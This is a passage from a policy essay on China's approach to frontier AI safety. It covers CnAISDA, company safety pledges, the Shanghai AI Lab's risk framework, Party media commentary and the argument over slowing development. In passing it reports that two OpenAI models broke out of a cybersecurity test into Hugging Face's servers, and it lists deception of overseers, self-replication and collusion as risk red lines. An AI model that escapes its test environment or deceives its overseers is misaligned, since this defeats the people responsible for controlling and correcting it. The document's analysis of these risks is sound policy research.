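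The design supports this reading of the government's motive. If the leadership had mainly worried about an uncontrollable Chinese model, it would have had more use for testers than for an English website. Bureaucratic rivalry could also explain the design. The Cyberspace Administration already oversaw safety/security evaluations, and ministries rarely give up powers willingly. In that case, CnAISDA's weakness reflects the difficulty of creating a new regulator in China more than what the leaders fear.

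The timing was awkward if the government mainly wanted a say in international discussions of AI safety. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. The listing probably discourages scientists from talking to each other, though it doesn't forbid it.

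Singer and colleagues saw more promise in ideas that spread without a treaty, and their best example was company pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers in several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks defining intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Zhipu AI signed at the time, and two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the Paris summit. In December 2024, a Chinese industry alliance linked to CAICT published a domestic version, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

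The Chinese pledges resemble the Seoul commitments but seem less demanding. The original six covered safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier safety, but included no promise to withhold a dangerous model. By October 2025, none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

### The test in Shanghai

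Singer and colleagues proposed that an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China would be whether top leaders engaged with frontier safety at WAIC in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments followed. They reported the results that October in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article for AI Frontiers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter by people who attended the conference, gives more detail.

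CnAISDA did well on visibility. It hosted a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. There, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. His job fits Singer and colleagues' guess about which agency was involved, though it doesn't prove it. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. His warning matters more than the same warning from a professor because CAICT advises the government and tests models.

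Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and said that humans should always control AI. According to Concordia AI, the official summary of his speech differed little from his message the year before.

The commitments changed only slightly. At the plenary, CAICT and other CnAISDA members released a revised version that added a seventh pledge, to take part in international dialogue on safety. The sixth pledge now covered preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk settings. It no longer mentioned AI agents or robots, and it did not define the frontier risks. The organisers also collected 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the pledges, but these were too general to show what any one company did.

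The two accounts differ on who signed. In AI Frontiers, Singer and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Concordia AI reported that five companies, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, had joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Concordia AI took its count from the organisers' website, which may have listed everyone who had signed either version. If so, DeepSeek didn't renew its pledge but never formally withdrew it. Its absence would still matter, because it had done more than any other company to convince the world that China could build frontier models.

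In a more substantial development, the Shanghai AI Lab published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI during the conference. The framework gives developers a procedure for identifying, measuring and reducing severe risks. It sets red lines that a model must not cross, and early warning indicators that come before them. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research without human control, deception of overseers, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The two organisations then tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against the indicators and red lines, and the laboratory used evaluation software from the British institute.

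Until then, Chinese researchers had rarely tested for dangers such as strategic deception, so the framework brought Chinese work much closer to British and American practice. It's also the clearest case of the informal spread of ideas that Singer and colleagues had described. But the framework is voluntary, and the Shanghai AI Lab produced it under its own name, so CnAISDA deserves little credit for it.

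In October, CnAISDA still had no budget, Chinese-language website or staff of its own. Many observers had expected the oversight system promised at the Third Plenum to include a national testing institute. Singer and colleagues concluded that China had so far built "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

### CnAISDA since 2025

CnAISDA has been less prominent since then. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reported that China sent a smaller delegation to the next global AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, than it had sent to Paris, and made fewer announcements. This may be partly because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. Tsinghua's experts still took part, including one who joined a side event on the science of frontier safety, but I-AIIG (2026) did not mention CnAISDA in its report of the trip.

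At WAIC in July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening discussion for just over 70 people, including foreign embassy officials. Yao opened it by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a scheme for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. I-AIIG's report of the evening, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), lists the same eight members as in 2025 and calls CnAISDA a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue. It mentions plans for more work on evaluation and standards, but no staff, budget or testing powers. According to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), I-AIIG held a forum on AI governance under its own name the same day for more than 300 people, so the network's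 best-known members can evidently attract a large audience without CnAISDA.

Other bodies took on more of the practical work. In February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark with a much greater focus on frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260, which is outside CnAISDA, set up a working group on AI safety that may speed up national standards.

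Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the 2026 conference, argued that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, he wrote that Shanghai builds the tools for testing models while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. He pointed out that China also governs semiconductors and biotechnology through overlapping institutions. On this view, CnAISDA's small size matters less because it is one part of a growing system.

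The argument is persuasive about expertise but not about authority. Triolo himself found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Lab could legally demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. The lab also builds models that compete with the ones it might test. According to an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* with Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who had welcomed the softer rules of 2023, Chinese regulation does not require developers to attack their own frontier models regularly to find dangerous behaviour, and relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government in time.

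## Did the experts change the Party's mind? The evidence to December 2026

In both Carnegie analyses, Chinese scientists warned about catastrophic AI before official language began to resemble their warnings. That order of events is weak evidence that the scientists influenced the Party, and Sheehan was right to be cautious about drawing that conclusion, as were Singer and colleagues. ChatGPT surprised scientists and officials at the same time, and foreign governments soon began holding summits about the dangers of AI. Either development could have changed official language without the scientists' influence.

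There are three main explanations for the change. Experts may have persuaded the leaders that advanced AI could escape control or help someone kill large numbers of people. The leaders may instead have had a diplomatic motive, since a government that talks about catastrophic risk is included in global discussions and looks responsible beside the United States. Or they may have applied an old concern with security and control to a new technology. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) described China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

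| | If experts persuaded the leaders | If the motive was diplomacy | If the motive was control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official words | Specific catastrophic risks appear in documents for Chinese officials | The strongest language is for foreigners, around summits | Threats to the regime and social order come first |
| Binding rules | Developers must test for dangerous capabilities | Little changes at home | Rules are strict, but mostly about content and registration |
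| Company practice | Companies test for catastrophic risks and sometimes hold models back | Companies sign pledges and do little else | Companies do what the regulator checks |
| When safety is costly | The state accepts some delay or lost business | Support ends where obligations begin | The state pays to protect its rule, but not to prevent speculative disasters |

The explanations can overlap. A skilled policy entrepreneur would tell a diplomat that safety work gives China a role in international talks, and tell a security official that a machine outside human control is also outside the Party's control. Evidence of diplomatic or political motives therefore doesn't rule out expert influence, because the experts may have succeeded by appealing to interests the leaders already had.

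### Official words

In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, led by the computer scientist Zheng Nanning. According to the official account, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks and challenges that China had never faced. He called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took the session as a sign that the experts might be having some influence.

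The session was for China's own leaders, which counts against a purely diplomatic motive. But Chinese officials also speak of early warning and emergency response when discussing floods and epidemics, and Xi's main theme was technological self-reliance. He also repeated his 2018 phrase about AI that is anquan, reliable and controllable. The session is good evidence that the leadership expected serious trouble from AI, but it gives little indication of what kind.

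The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released in September 2025, is much more specific. Sheehan and Singer examined it in their article that October and found three important changes from the 2024 version. One concerned jobs. The other two are closer to the scientists' warnings:

- **Misuse of open models.** The drafters warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that a flaw in a base model could spread to everything built on it. Sheehan and Singer called this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of such risks. The proposed remedy was only to assess the spread of flaws more carefully.
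- **Catastrophic risks.** The drafters recognised that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed excluding sensitive material from training data. A new appendix put human control at the top of a list of principles. For extreme situations, the drafters suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click shutdown.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

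The framework is not binding, but it may lead to rules that are. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard that would grade AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it.

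Sheehan and Singer also asked whether the framework was meant mainly for a foreign audience. It came with an English translation, and the drafters linked the first version to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But the Cyberspace Administration released the new version during its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. The first version had also led to Chinese standards. They concluded that the main audience was domestic. This seems right, and it makes diplomacy a poor explanation for the framework.

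The framework does not show that experts had persuaded the Party, because many of its contributors were themselves experts, from research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. It is excellent evidence of what China's technical community believes but only indirect evidence of what the leaders believe, though the regulator that guided the project was willing to publish it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described a government that had become more cautious while academics continued to debate intensely, apparently with limited effect on policy.

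In 2026 the Party's press published more direct warnings, though not consistently. In January the *People's Daily* ran a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi. But in June an essay on the website of *Qiushi*, the CCP Central Committee's theoretical journal, described AI as a tool without consciousness. Its author attributed panic about machines replacing people to ignorance of the technology, and thought such confusion could lead to strategic misjudgement.

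Then, in July, two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commentary on the *Qiushi* website said that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk. The experts it cited were foreign: Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and, on the sceptical side, Yann LeCun. This suggests a fourth, rival explanation, that events abroad changed minds more than Chinese scientists did. The commentary also had a diplomatic use. It blamed the accident on America's market-led approach and insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

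The most striking passage appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November. Its author warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and that the passage may be the journal's view and not a change of policy. The *Qiushi* website republished the passage in an extract eleven days later, so the editors evidently did not regard it as a slip.

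The article's author, however, placed the threat to survival after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Because rivalry between countries made broad agreement unlikely, the author recommended starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and did not include preventing an intelligence explosion. The article's wording is the best evidence yet that the scientists' central fear has reached the Party's most authoritative publications, but its proposals are mostly about diplomacy and development.

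An essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, fits the control explanation better. On 13 September 2026 he named six main risks from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime, as Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's fear of people using AI to tear society apart was more immediate than its fear of rogue machines. But a minister responsible for protecting the regime would be expected to list risks to it, so his essay is a better guide to his ministry's views than to those of the whole leadership.

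### Rules and company practice

Binding rules offer the weakest evidence that the experts persuaded the Party. TC260's 2024 requirements mentioned catastrophic dangers but set no pass mark for them. The safeguards for AI agents that Sheehan described as emerging in July 2026 may eventually bear on loss of control, since they concern what a system may do without asking a person. But neither requires testing whether a model can help make a pathogen or evade its operator.

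Sheehan and Singer expected content control to remain the main driver of binding rules. The control explanation predicts this pattern. A leadership that had only recently begun to fear catastrophe might also produce it for a while, because tests for dangerous capabilities are still immature everywhere and regulators tend to start with what they can measure. That reason becomes weaker each year, particularly now that the Shanghai AI Lab has tested models against its own red lines.

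The companies are harder to judge. Several signed safety pledges, as the 2025 paper described, but some of their leaders now speak openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu's chief executive had signed the 2024 Beijing statement of red lines, one of which was that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Zhipu could stay within that line by approving each step, but there is no sign in the plan that signing made the company more hesitant.

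jacquesthibs' impression was that Chinese companies had begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet the possibility of systems far beyond it. This would explain why they can sign statements about extreme risk while pursuing the abilities that worry the scientists most.

Competition affects individual researchers too. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translated a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to match his skills within a year. Liu wrote that slowing his company's work would achieve nothing because other companies would build the same systems, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was mainly worried about his trade and a few companies controlling the best AI. He especially did not want Anthropic, the American developer that talks most about safety, to be one of them.

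### The argument over slowing down

Statements in favour of safety are easy to make, so the most informative cases are those where safety would require China to give something up. The biggest such case in 2026 began on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace frontier AI development. Within days, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed it, calling the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance (ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). The *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script".

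This is weaker evidence against the idea that experts had changed the Party's mind than it first appears. In their November article, Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official attacks overwhelmingly concerned Amodei's treatment of China and hardly touched pacing itself. They noted that he had also asked for tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one. He had said America could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian governments allowed. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a *Global Times* report, Chinese experts went further and described both sides of the American debate as ways of containing China.

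The timing supports Sheehan and Zhuang. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had said that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government did not react. In February, *China Daily*, a state newspaper for foreign readers, had published an article titled *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026). The idea of slowing down was evidently not taboo before Amodei linked it to export controls. However, the government's silence does not show that it agreed, and nobody in June or July was asking Beijing to do anything.

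The rejection is therefore consistent with all three explanations. A leadership that sincerely feared AI would still refuse a plan that kept its rival ahead and cut off its own supply of chips, and so would a leadership that cared only about diplomacy or its own power.

Sheehan and Zhuang also argued that China's wider technology and policy community was sceptical of pacing without rejecting it. Many doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable. In conversations, however, some influential members of the AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one possible response. Readers cannot check these conversations, though they can more easily confirm the public scepticism, such as Liu's distrust of Anthropic. The private interest would matter most for the persuasion explanation, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed people who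 were willing to talk to American researchers.

The two governments agreed on some steps that committed them to little. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. SCSP (2026) noted in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side had agreed to slow anything down. Xi said during the visit that AI must remain under human control, while Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". After another meeting in November, Trump said the two leaders would do "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs found little more detail in China's short record of the meeting.

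Open models are a better test of the experts' influence than pacing, because China could restrict the release of dangerous ones without anyone else's agreement. Framework 2.0 had described how criminals might use open models. Ten months later, Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at WAIC. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer thought this notable because of speculation that Chinese companies would soon stop releasing their models. Xi may believe that today's open models are not dangerous enough to restrict. But open release also brings Chinese companies users and influence abroad, and so far those benefits have outweighed the experts' warnings.

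### Whether the stance could change

Singer attributed China's refusal to slow AI development to geopolitics, and suggested that China's position might change as Chinese companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models (Leicht and Singer 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. According to *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026), he said that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones were reporting, and should therefore build faster. Huawei sells AI chips, so Xu has a commercial reason to want faster development. But if he and Singer are both right about how people come to fear AI, the laboratories will start to worry only once their models are dangerous, and the professors' warnings will have little effect before then.

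Gao Wen's recent remarks fit poorly with the 2024 article's account. Sheehan had cited Gao's name on the 2021 paper about catastrophic AGI as an early sign of elite concern. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, shortly after Amodei and Altman had published new essays about slowing down, Gao said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, relayed these remarks from a *South China Morning Post* report.

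Gao did make an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Those are close to the dangers in the 2021 paper, so he has not necessarily abandoned it. In 2024 he had also described AGI as distant. But under his position, it is hard to know which systems to restrict. Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If Xue is right, a regulator who waits for a system to qualify for Gao's exception may act too late.

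The forum also shows why experts' public statements are hard to use as evidence of influence. The Foreign Ministry had already rejected slowing down, so by December the professors may have been following the Party's line at least as much as shaping it. That makes Xue's caution more informative, though he did not call for a slowdown either.

### Are outsiders listening to the wrong people?

The critics' main complaint is that foreigners hear from an unrepresentative group of Chinese experts and mistake its views for the state's. Colville made this case in the China Media Project article that named both Sheehan and Singer. He pointed out that ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge had contributed to the content-centred standard for generative AI. So had two scientists who co-wrote a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. Sample test questions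 connected with the standard treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The same people could therefore discuss catastrophic risks with foreigners and help build political controls at home.

This is a fair warning about what "AI safety" means in a Chinese pledge. It doesn't prove that the concern about catastrophe is false, since a scientist can work on both. But outsiders do sometimes read too much into such evidence. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collects encouraging statements by Chinese officials and scientists and cites the 2025 Carnegie paper. Such a collection can show that these views exist, but not how common they are or whether they affect decisions.

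Carnegie's Sheehan and Singer have conceded part of the criticism. They wrote that China weighs development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and that its testing for frontier risks lags behind America's. They argued only that the attention to technical detail might be giving substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk.

Sheehan replied differently in his July 2026 article, proposing "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own systems because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. The two countries would share some methods for detecting dangerous abilities, provided these methods improved safety much more than capability. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. Neither side would need to trust the other's promises, because each can judge from technical discussions whether the other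 has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards.

The argument makes the leaders' sincerity less important, because a Party that wants to stay in power has its own reasons to prevent an AI from escaping control, even if experts never persuaded it to care about humanity. But self-interest leads to precautions only if the leaders believe the danger is real and close, so the experts still have to convince them of that. Dialogue also doesn't fully solve the problem of unrepresentative contacts, because a government can send its best-informed safety specialists to the meeting and ignore them at home.

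Sheehan added that safety must not become a bargaining chip, and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to offer more of it in exchange for looser controls on chips. This condition could help to tell the motives apart, because a leadership that had come to fear its own models would have reason to test them whether or not it got the chips.
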